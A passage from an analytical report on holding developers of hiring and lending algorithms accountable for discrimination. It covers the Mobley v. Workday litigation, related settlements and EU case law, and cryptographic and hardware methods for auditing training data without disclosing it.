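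An impressive alternative can also be an accident. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that any definition based on comparing models runs into serious trouble without held-out test data. Suppose an expert trains 100 alternatives and tests them all on the same 500 men and 500 women. Each would really select 55% of men and 45% of women, a gap of ten percentage points. The standard error of the measured gap is

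√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 500] ≈ 3.1 percentage points

If the models' results varied independently, the model with the smallest measured gap among the 100 would on average come out about 2.5 standard errors below the true gap, at only about two points. Models trained on the same records tend to make similar errors, so the understatement would usually be smaller, but the expert should still test that model on people she hasn't used before. Last year's applicants would work well, if the chain recorded how they turned out.

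Even complete access may not settle whether an alternative model is accurate enough. In 2020, the lending platform Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would monitor Upstart's credit model. The monitor found an alternative that reduced the disparity in approvals for black applicants, but Upstart disputed whether it predicted defaults accurately enough. The dispute was unresolved when the monitor published its final report in 2024. More data can be used to measure how much accuracy a lender would lose by reducing a disparity, but how much it must give up is a legal question.

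Under Title VII, the applicant must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative. If she finds the alternative with data obtained during the lawsuit, the employer can say that nobody offered it earlier. Some critics say that choosing a model because it selects more women is itself disparate treatment. Kim's narrow reading of *Ricci* is a reasonable answer to this objection when a developer makes the choice before anyone applies, but a developer may not want to be the first to test it in court.

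### How Workday became a defendant

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether the maker of a hiring tool must answer for discrimination in other companies' hiring. Workday sells personnel software to employers. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes one application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected less than an hour later. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs see as a possible signal of his race, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Karvonen and Marks found that Morehouse changed language models' decisions, which makes this plausible in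 general, but they did not test Workday's tools.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because it did not show how Workday fell under the discrimination statutes. Those statutes regulate employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Mobley amended his complaint, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting his argument that Workday could be liable.

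In July 2024, Lin accepted one of his theories, that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. The statutes count an employer's agents as employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday could plausibly be an agent because its customers had handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Lin found that Workday was not an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for its customers. If the agent theory holds up, a vendor can't avoid liability by blaming the employer, and the employer can still be liable too.

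Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She relied on the number and speed of the rejections and on Mobley's allegation that Workday's systems used biased training data, which she had not seen. At this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. A claimant can therefore get past this stage with an allegation about training data, but has to prove the case later.

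In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley only had to meet a lenient standard. He met it by alleging a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. That July, the court extended the collective to people assessed with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that those tools used different algorithms, but the court put off deciding the issue.

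### What the plaintiffs asked to see

The fight over evidence has mostly been about test results and applicants' records. The N.D. California District Court's discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) lists the plaintiffs' early requests. They asked for the group membership of the people in the data Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this. The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's internal audits and its customers' records of applicants. Other requests covered documents about how Workday had developed its services, which would most likely contain any information about training data. Beeler did not rule on those requests because the lawyers disagreed about whether they had properly discussed them first.

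The plaintiffs' lawyers then lost a lot of time in ways that better access to data would not have prevented. They never filed the further arguments Beeler had asked for, according to a later order published by Justia, and seem not to have opened whole volumes of Workday's documents for months. In January 2026, the judge said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

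Beeler decided the main disputes on 29 May 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. Workday had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not for business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. PYMNTS reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its audits, but the more detailed account by Maatman and colleagues says that the privilege ruling covered the data itself.

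The plaintiffs lost on the customers' records for a different reason. A party to a US lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the contract under which each customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. Workday stored the records but had no legal right to obtain them on demand, so Beeler found that it did not control them. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers they subpoenaed had already told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to resolve this together.

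This order weakens the outcome-based route more than the case for training data. Outcome data is the natural evidence for the first step, but here it is scattered among customers who are not defendants, and the tests that might have replaced it are confidential. A vendor would have more trouble using Beeler's reasoning on privilege to protect its training data, because engineers use that data to build a product, not to get legal advice. But if a vendor trained its model on records that still belong to its customers, it might make the same argument about control again.

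Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs its own EEO-1 reports, in which large employers count their staff by sex, race and type of job, and its documents for the federal office that monitors government contractors. Because Workday uses its own hiring tools, she thought these records were relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. They are a modest substitute, since EEO-1 reports don't record age and count people who were hired, not those who applied. CDF Labor Law notes Beeler's point that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence. It adds that if an employer fails to keep adverse-impact data, a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer that there was a disparity.

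### Workday's case since the summer

Workday has had less success challenging the legal basis of the claims. In March 2026, Lin rejected its argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims based on age, a ruling that employment lawyer Heather Bussing examines in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how the software could have detected her cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs then added that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies such as medical leave, and the claim survived in June. This claim closely resembles the invented career gap, and proving it would mainly require an expert to test how the software treats such gaps.

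The June ruling also strengthened the case against developers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, an agent such as Workday is liable for its own conduct as well as its customers'. Workday allegedly built and ran the tools from its California headquarters, so applicants living elsewhere could sue under the state's law. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age claims.

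On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which would let them sue together. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases, which Workday denies. In its reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that the three challenged features came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on and configures them. It also wants Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, because it sees no evidence that its AI scored most of them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

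Workday itself cited its training data as a reason to treat the three features separately. The plaintiffs should be able to check that claim, though a description of each dataset might be enough for that. None of the rulings described here orders Workday to produce the data.

Workday also argues that the outcome evidence has gaps. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or no response, at 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that did not.

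That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected anyway. What matters is whether older applicants do worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature is on. Suppose employers with the feature advance 10% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones, while employers without it advance 10% and 9%. The gap is four percentage points with the feature and one without:

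(10 − 6) − (10 − 9) = 3 percentage points

If the employers and jobs are otherwise similar, the feature accounts for about three points. An expert could calculate this from applicants' ages, the employers' decisions and a list of which employers had switched the feature on. She might estimate missing ages from graduation dates. Workday's entire training set would not show her how many people it rejected.

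*Mobley* shows that a developer can be taken to court and questioned without anyone first seeing its training data. It is not yet an example of a developer being held accountable, because as of early December 2026 no court has found that Workday discriminated.

### Two settlements in Massachusetts

Lenders often build the models they use, which makes it easier to decide who is responsible. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms by using the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who fail to repay their loans. The office also objected to a rule that automatically turned down applicants without at least a green card. Earnest denied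 wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for disparate impact, keep written policies and report to the attorney general.

Most of the allegations did not depend on the contents of a dataset. Investigators could find the default rate in a list of the model's inputs and the immigration rule in the company's procedures. The allegation that Earnest had failed to test its models concerned the company's conduct. But the attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions, so her office had learned something about where the labels came from. The settlement counts against the claim that the public must be able to see the training data, but it does not refute the weaker claim that someone outside the company must know something about it.

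Tenants in the same state had already settled with SafeRent, which sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a black woman with a housing voucher, sued after a landlord using the score turned her down. She and other applicants argued that the score relied on credit history and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. In 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, without admitting fault, and to stop scoring voucher holders in many cases unless an independent organisation validates the score. The settlement restricted the score's use without requiring anyone to repair its training data.

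Neither company had to defend its model at trial. The attorney general's case comes closer to meeting Bovens's standard of accountability, because Earnest had to deal with an official who could demand answers.

### Who still enforces these rules

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give them low priority (Executive Order 14281), and in September the EEOC ordered its staff to close their investigations of such claims. One of those investigations concerned a complaint by Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. In November 2025, a federal court in Washington dismissed her suit against the EEOC because a person can't normally force an agency to investigate someone else. However, Maatman and colleagues point out that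 the statute has not changed and that she could still sue Amazon herself.

The EEOC's withdrawal made less difference to AI litigation than one might expect. Even before the executive order, the agency had never sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), which evidently doesn't count iTutorGroup's programmed age limits as AI. But an agency can demand records during an investigation, before anyone files a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs have to persuade a judge before they can get records, and Mobley took more than three years to reach the May 2026 order. The disparate impact case on its way to the Supreme Court could also weaken their claims.

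States have moved in different directions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that omits that duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law helps an applicant sue the employer but gives her no new information about the vendor's model.

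California's employment regulations do more to preserve evidence. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. This partly achieves what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted, that the material exist when a court asks for it. The regulations don't entitle a rejected applicant to see the data before she sues.

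### When secrecy counts against the defendant

European law can instead place the risk of missing information on the company that withholds it. The Court of Justice of the EU did this in *Danfoss* (C-109/88) in 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid a basic wage for each grade and added supplements for qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees couldn't tell how it had calculated their supplements. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more on average than women.

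The Court held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. She doesn't have to explain a disparity whose causes only the employer can know. The ruling would fit well if the system used a model's scores instead of the supplements. EU directives now extend a similar rule to discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, disability and age. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must disprove it.

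The claimant still needs facts from which a court can presume discrimination. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice to a German company for a job whose requirements she met, and it rejected her both times without an interview. She asked who had got the job. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012 that EU anti-discrimination law gave her no right to know. However, a court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider an employer's refusal to provide any information, along with other circumstances, such as the company not disputing her qualifications. She still lost when the case returned to Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2013.

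The two cases differ mainly in the outcome data available. The Danish union had average wages for a group of workers, which, combined with the employer's secrecy, were enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. Meister had only her own rejections. An applicant turned down by a hiring model is usually in Meister's position, unless a union, regulator or journalist has collected results for many people. With those results, the applicant may be able to win without seeing any training data.

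To rebut the presumption, the employer has to justify its practice. It may disclose the training data to do this, but it doesn't have to. It could instead point to a study of later job performance, or decide it would rather lose one case than reveal how its screening works. A judgment against an employer that discloses nothing can compensate the applicant without revealing what is wrong with the model.

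The rule also puts pressure on the wrong party if the aim is to hold developers accountable. The defendant in a European hiring case is normally the employer, and the software vendor may never have to explain itself to the court. The employer may know no more about the training data than the applicant does, but its ignorance won't excuse it, so it has a reason to demand documents and compensation from the vendor by contract. A supermarket chain with thousands of vacancies might get them, but a small shop probably has to accept the vendor's terms.

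## Obstacles to access, and ways to check data without disclosing it

Even when a court or an important customer asks for training data, the vendor may have reasons to refuse, some of them good, and their strength depends on the model. A table of 50,000 job applications contains a lot of personal information but is unlikely to lead to a copyright suit. The text used to train a general-purpose language model exposes the vendor to copyright claims and is too long for anyone to read.

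### Trade secrets and copyright

Developers spend a lot of money on experiments to find out which data to use, how to clean it and in what proportions to mix it. A rival that learned the results could skip the failed experiments. The law firm Goodwin reports that one industry group opposed California's training data law, arguing that it would force companies to reveal proprietary information and so favor large incumbents over start-ups. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has since taken a similar complaint to court.

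This is a reasonable objection to publishing the data, but a weaker one to confidential access. A judge can let an applicant's expert examine a dataset and forbid her to discuss it outside the case. Many of the facts that matter most in a discrimination case are also of little use to a competitor. For example, a rival vendor would gain almost nothing from learning that only 100 of the 50,000 applications came from older people, though this would be important to an investigator. The objection is stronger when the investigator wants the whole dataset and the training code so that she can build alternative models.

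Developers may also be reluctant to disclose their training data for fear of copyright liability. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which notes this reluctance, offers tests of whether one language model derives from another. It suggests testing on whatever part of the data a developer is willing to disclose, such as the order in which it used Wikipedia articles. That may work for tracing where a model came from, but an investigator looking for discrimination can't let the developer choose which data to disclose.

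An auditor could limit what she takes away. To measure how strongly a text collection associates nursing with women, she needs word counts, not a list of books. The developer might still worry that authors would subpoena her notes, so it would want a court order or a statute to protect the notes, not just her promise. The public has little interest in shielding developers from valid copyright claims, but a legislator who wants developers to cooperate on discrimination may have to keep discrimination audits separate from those claims.

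### The privacy of people in the data

Job applicants did not agree to let strangers read their applications. Removing their names may not protect them, because a university, a graduation year and three past employers can be enough to identify someone. Such data can also leak easily, as when Rotterdam accidentally released welfare records in the source code of a web page.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) argue in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that organisations should not use privacy as an excuse to withhold what auditors need. They want organisations to publish, at a minimum, statistics on how a system treats each group, and to provide controlled access to individual records. Their paper is about the data used in audits, mostly outcome data, but the same methods can protect training data.

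One such method is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each total so that the published figures reveal very little about whether any particular person is in the data. Suppose a tool selected 210 of 1,000 women and the noise typically changes a total by about three. The published figure might be 213, which changes the selection rate from 21% to 21.3%. But if the tool selected two of ten blind applicants, the same noise could easily change the published figure to five or to a negative number.

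Zaccour and colleagues also point out that auditors can't investigate why a disparity exists from totals alone. Explaining a disparity is the main reason to want training data, so published totals can't fully replace access to the records.

### Too much to read

Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3 a year earlier. If a token is three quarters of a word, 36 trillion tokens are 27 trillion words. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reads 30 million words a year. A hundred reviewers working for a year would therefore read about one word in 9,000.

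She can still learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose the collection consists of 36 billion documents of 750 words each, and she reads 10,000 of them, which takes three months. If 20% of all documents mention somebody's occupation, the standard error of her estimate is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000) = 0.004

Her estimate will usually be within 0.8 percentage points of the truth. The size of the collection makes almost no difference to this.

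A sample is much worse at finding rare things. Suppose one document in a million claims that people from some ethnic group make dishonest employees. The collection then contains 36,000 such documents, but the chance that her sample includes none of them is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

To have a 95% chance of finding even one, she would have to read about three million documents, which would take 75 years.

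Software can search the whole collection, though it makes mistakes. If a program wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, it will produce about 36 million false flags and at most 36,000 correct ones. A slower, more accurate program could then check the flagged documents. Reviewing this much data is therefore expensive but possible, as long as the reviewer can run software on all of it.

The size of the training data is a poor excuse for not checking it for most models that make decisions about people. Amsterdam trained its welfare model on about 3,400 past investigations, and a laptop can tabulate the hypothetical vendor's 50,000 applications in a moment.

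### Lost and scattered records

Sometimes the developer can't say what is in its data. Goodwin describes models built from many sources, some without clear origins or licences. He or she also says that a developer using someone else's dataset or pretrained model may be practically unable to check whether it contains personal data. Amsterdam had good intentions and a small dataset, but still couldn't reproduce the split between its training and test records.

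Developers could avoid much of this by keeping better records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record for each training run, covering the dataset version, how the developer sampled from it, the code, the settings and the random seeds. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so a buyer can check that the record describes the model she received. With a record like this, Amsterdam could probably have recovered its split. But a signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false, and the method can't recover records a developer has already lost.

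The EU also relies on contracts. Once the AI Act's postponed duties take effect, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) makes breaches of this requirement punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

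### When nobody recorded race or disability

Even a complete dataset may lack the facts an investigator most needs, such as each person's sex and race. The invented vendor's records show who had a career gap and who got an interview, but not who was a woman or who was black. An investigator can see from them that recruiters passed over people with gaps, but not whether recruiters treated women with gaps worse than men with gaps, or rejected black applicants who were as well qualified as white ones. Companies often avoid collecting data on sex and race, sometimes because they believe this keeps their decisions fair.

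She can try to infer group membership. A common method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / [the sum of the same product over all groups]

Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to three in every 100,000 of the country's black people and one in every 100,000 of its white people. The probability that he is black is then

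(0.40 × 3) / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1) ≈ 67%

The formula assumes that within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true. It also gives only a probability, so an investigator who counts everyone above 50% as black will misclassify some people.

Errors in classifying applicants by race can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. Suppose an investigator misclassifies 200 of 1,000 black applicants as white and 200 of 1,000 white applicants as black.

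| | Pass rate, people counted as black | Pass rate, people counted as white | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Errors unrelated to the outcome | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Errors related to the outcome | 56% | 84% | 0.67 |

In the second row, the errors mix the two groups and lift the ratio above the four-fifths guideline. In the third, the black applicants she counts as white pass at a rate of 80%, and the white applicants she counts as black pass at 60%. This could happen if black people who live in wealthy, mostly white areas tend to have careers like their neighbours'. To tell which way her estimate is wrong, she needs a sample of people whose group she knows.

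Disability is even harder to infer, because surnames and addresses reveal little about it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm people with disabilities, and such harm is hard to detect when a dataset has no disability field. Asking applicants directly and explaining why may help, though some will decline. Where a state keeps good records, the Dutch student grants case offers a better model. The national statistics office matched students to their origins and released only totals.

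### What EU law now permits

European companies have had a legal reason to avoid recording ethnicity or disability. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, forbids using data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex or age. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that it can also cover sensitive facts inferred from ordinary data, so guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the problem.

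The original AI Act let the makers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models. The EU adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The Omnibus's preamble says the permission should be available before the main duties on high-risk systems begin, so that companies can prepare for them.

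Every company that relies on Article 4a must show that no other data would work, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also protect the data it uses, restrict access to it and record why it was needed. Companies should often be able to meet the condition on synthetic data, since Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records understate disparities or make them disappear.

Other conditions make it harder for outsiders to hold a developer to account. The sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", and the article makes no exception for auditors. The developer must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the developer may have already lawfully destroyed the records it used to measure how its tool treated her ethnic group.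 The developer could keep the group totals, provided they don't identify anyone, and a regulator would be wise to require this.

Privacy advocates have the opposite worry. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for the use of sensitive data to remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary", but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still says the law weakens or complicates the safeguards. The wider permission also creates no duty to look for bias, and Article 4a says this explicitly for systems outside the high-risk category.

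### Bringing the auditor to the data

A simple way to protect a dataset is to keep it where it is. In a secure data environment, an auditor works on a computer that the vendor or a neutral host controls, and someone checks her results before she takes them away. In a stricter version, she never sees the records but writes the analysis for the host to run, as Amsterdam's officials did for the reporters. The stricter version fits Article 4a better, because an auditor who looked at applicants' ethnicity would arguably be one of the "other parties" that are not allowed access.

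This costs little and works with any dataset that the host can process. The auditor can ask almost any question, including ones she thinks of halfway through. But she has to trust that the records on the computer are the ones used to train the model. If she only sends in her analysis, she also has to trust that the host ran it honestly. Cryptographers and hardware makers have developed ways to reduce the need for both kinds of trust.

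### Fixing the data before a dispute

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The vendor takes its dataset D and a secret random number r and computes

c = H(r, D)

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing a single record changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find another dataset with the same code. The random number r prevents outsiders from testing guesses about what D contains. The vendor publishes c or leaves it with a regulator. If a dispute arises, the vendor shows D and r to the judge's expert, who recomputes the code and compares it with c.

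A variant lets the vendor reveal the dataset a few records at a time. The vendor hashes each of the 50,000 records separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. To prove that record 31,407 was in the dataset, the vendor reveals that record and 16 of the intermediate codes. An auditor can wait until the vendor has published the final code, then pick 2,000 record numbers at random and demand those records, so the vendor can't select flattering ones. The proof stays small even for very large collections, since 36 billion documents would need only 36 intermediate codes for each document revealed.

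*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes that an agency use cryptographic commitments, which keep information secret but prevent the agency from changing it later. The agency would commit to its decision rule before looking at any cases. For each person, it would also commit to the data it used and the decision it reached. It would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data in it. Anyone could check that the agency had applied the rule it had committed to, and a court could later order it to reveal the committed information.

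This would stop an agency from inventing a rule after the fact to justify a rejection, but the agency could still apply a discriminatory rule consistently. For example, an applicant with a career gap could be certain that the screener had used the same weight of −1.2 for her as for everyone else.

Similarly, a commitment to training data shows that nobody altered the data later, but not that it was complete or representative when the vendor committed to it. A vendor could remove the records of the most prejudiced client, commit to the remaining records and train the model on all of them, including those it removed. To catch this, an auditor needs evidence of whether the model was trained only on the committed data.

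### Hardware enclaves

An enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone on another computer can check the signature to confirm which program is running. A vendor and an auditor could agree on a program that counts interviews by sex, load the 50,000 records into an enclave and receive a signed table of totals that neither could have faked.

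The same hardware can be used to verify claims about training. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that signs statements about a dataset's statistics, a language model's training or tuning, and its test results. Large datasets don't fit in an enclave's memory, and training programs read them in random order. The system therefore uses a hash that gives the same code whatever the order, so it can check records as it reads them. It ran on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a type of specialised chip (GPU) used to train large models, and added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

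Scale was long the main difficulty. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that the most widely available enclaves are on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that enclaves on GPUs could not yet span several chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. That has started to change. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters across eight protected GPUs in one machine, and training ran 10% to 13% slower than without the protection. They work for a company called Confidential.ai. They didn't test whether the protection holds, or measure training across several machines, which the largest models require.

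An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip makers and worry about tampering, because the vendor may own the building where the chips are. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the rest of the computer, but they leave out physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Those are serious omissions if the vendor being audited has physical access to the servers. A signed statement that a model was trained on certain records also doesn't show that those records fairly represent the people who apply.

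### Proving that a model is fair

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. They rely on random checks, which are very good at exposing false calculations. Suppose a vendor says that two formulas in x, with no power higher than x³, are identical. If they differ, they can give the same answer for at most three values of x. An auditor who tries one value at random from a trillion has at most a three-in-a-trillion chance of missing the difference. Proof systems turn a model's calculations into formulas of this general kind. The vendor commits to its numbers beforehand, and extra randomness hides them from the auditor.

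*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used such proofs to establish an upper limit on a model's disparity between two groups. The method needs the model's secret weights and some statistics about the people the model will be used on, mainly how much the average of each feature differs between the groups. It doesn't need the training data. It produced a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, whereas earlier systems could handle only hundreds or thousands of parameters.

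The proof depends on the statistics being accurate for the applicants, and census figures that describe the country well may describe a supermarket's applicants badly. The ceiling applies to the model's average scores, but a cut-off can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in decisions. In the invented case, applicants without a career gap score 62% and those with one score 33%, so men average 59.3% and women 53.5%. The difference is less than six points, but the supermarket's 50% cut-off passes 90% of the men and 70% of the women, a gap of 20 points.

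Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to language models. The order of the steps is what makes their method useful for an audit:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the difference in average error between texts about two groups.
2. The developer commits to its model.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them, reports the result and proves that the committed model produced it.

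The developer can't tune the model to the test, because it has to commit to a model before it sees the texts. It also can't secretly run the test on a different model that would do better. The researchers estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that the auditor can check it in under half a second. They got these estimates by timing the main components on artificial numbers and adding up the results, and did not run a full audit.

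Each of those times is for a text of 512 tokens, roughly a page. Gao and colleagues' hiring test used 24,024 pairs of applications. If each application needed its own 131-second proof, one GPU would take 73 days to generate all the proofs. An auditor would probably settle for fewer pairs or ask the developer to use more GPUs.

The method makes an audit of outputs more trustworthy, but it proves nothing about training data, even though its name is short for "proof of training". This is a reason to think access to training data is less necessary for accountability, since a regulator could confirm a disparity in a secret model without learning anything about the data behind it. The regulator would still have to check that employers use the committed model.

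### Proving how a model was trained

Other proofs do cover training. The vendor commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a stated training program produces that model from that dataset. This closes the gap that commitments alone leave open, because a vendor that trained on the prejudiced client's records could not produce a valid proof for a dataset without them, unless that dataset happened to produce the same model.

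The computation required depends heavily on the type of model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) covers XGBoost, a popular program for building models that, like Rotterdam's, consist of many decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a kind of post-training that needs little computation because it leaves most of a language model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Liang and colleagues compiled the computing requirements of two older systems.

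| System | What it trained | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | A model of the same type as the invented screener, with about 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after about an hour for the commitment |
| Kaizen (2024) | An image network with 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes for each training step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A small addition to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds for each training step |
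| *ZKBoost* | 100 decision trees, on 30,001 credit records | 22 minutes for the whole training |

With Kaizen, a modest run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. The same number of steps in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would take about two days at the faster rate. Proving the full training of a leading language model this way would be infeasible.

The result for decision trees matters more for discrimination, because lenders and public agencies often use such models on tables of personal records. A bank could easily spare the 22 minutes the proof took, but the proof also involved sending 61 gigabytes of data between the two computers, and it would have to be repeated for each new auditor. Some of the researchers work for JPMorgan, which suggests at least some industry interest.

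Once a vendor has proved that its model was trained on a sealed dataset, it can answer questions about that dataset without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets an auditor request a calculation on the sealed data and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, the auditor could ask what share of the applicants with career gaps got interviews, or how many records came from each client. The same survey describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree met a fairness rule during training and keeps both the data and the tree secret.

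An auditor who gets answers from ZkAudit learns about the training data without seeing any records, and that counts as training data transparency. A developer that accepts ZkAudit's proofs can no longer argue that transparency would reveal its secrets or applicants' private information. It can still object to particular questions, since enough precise answers about small groups would eventually identify people.

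For larger models, researchers have looked for evidence that is less demanding to produce than a complete proof. Choi and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a language model temporarily performs better on text it has just learned from. If a developer hands over its data and some saved versions of the model, an auditor can check whether each version does unusually well on the data the developer says was used just before that version was saved. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can show all the expected signs of having learned from the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data too.

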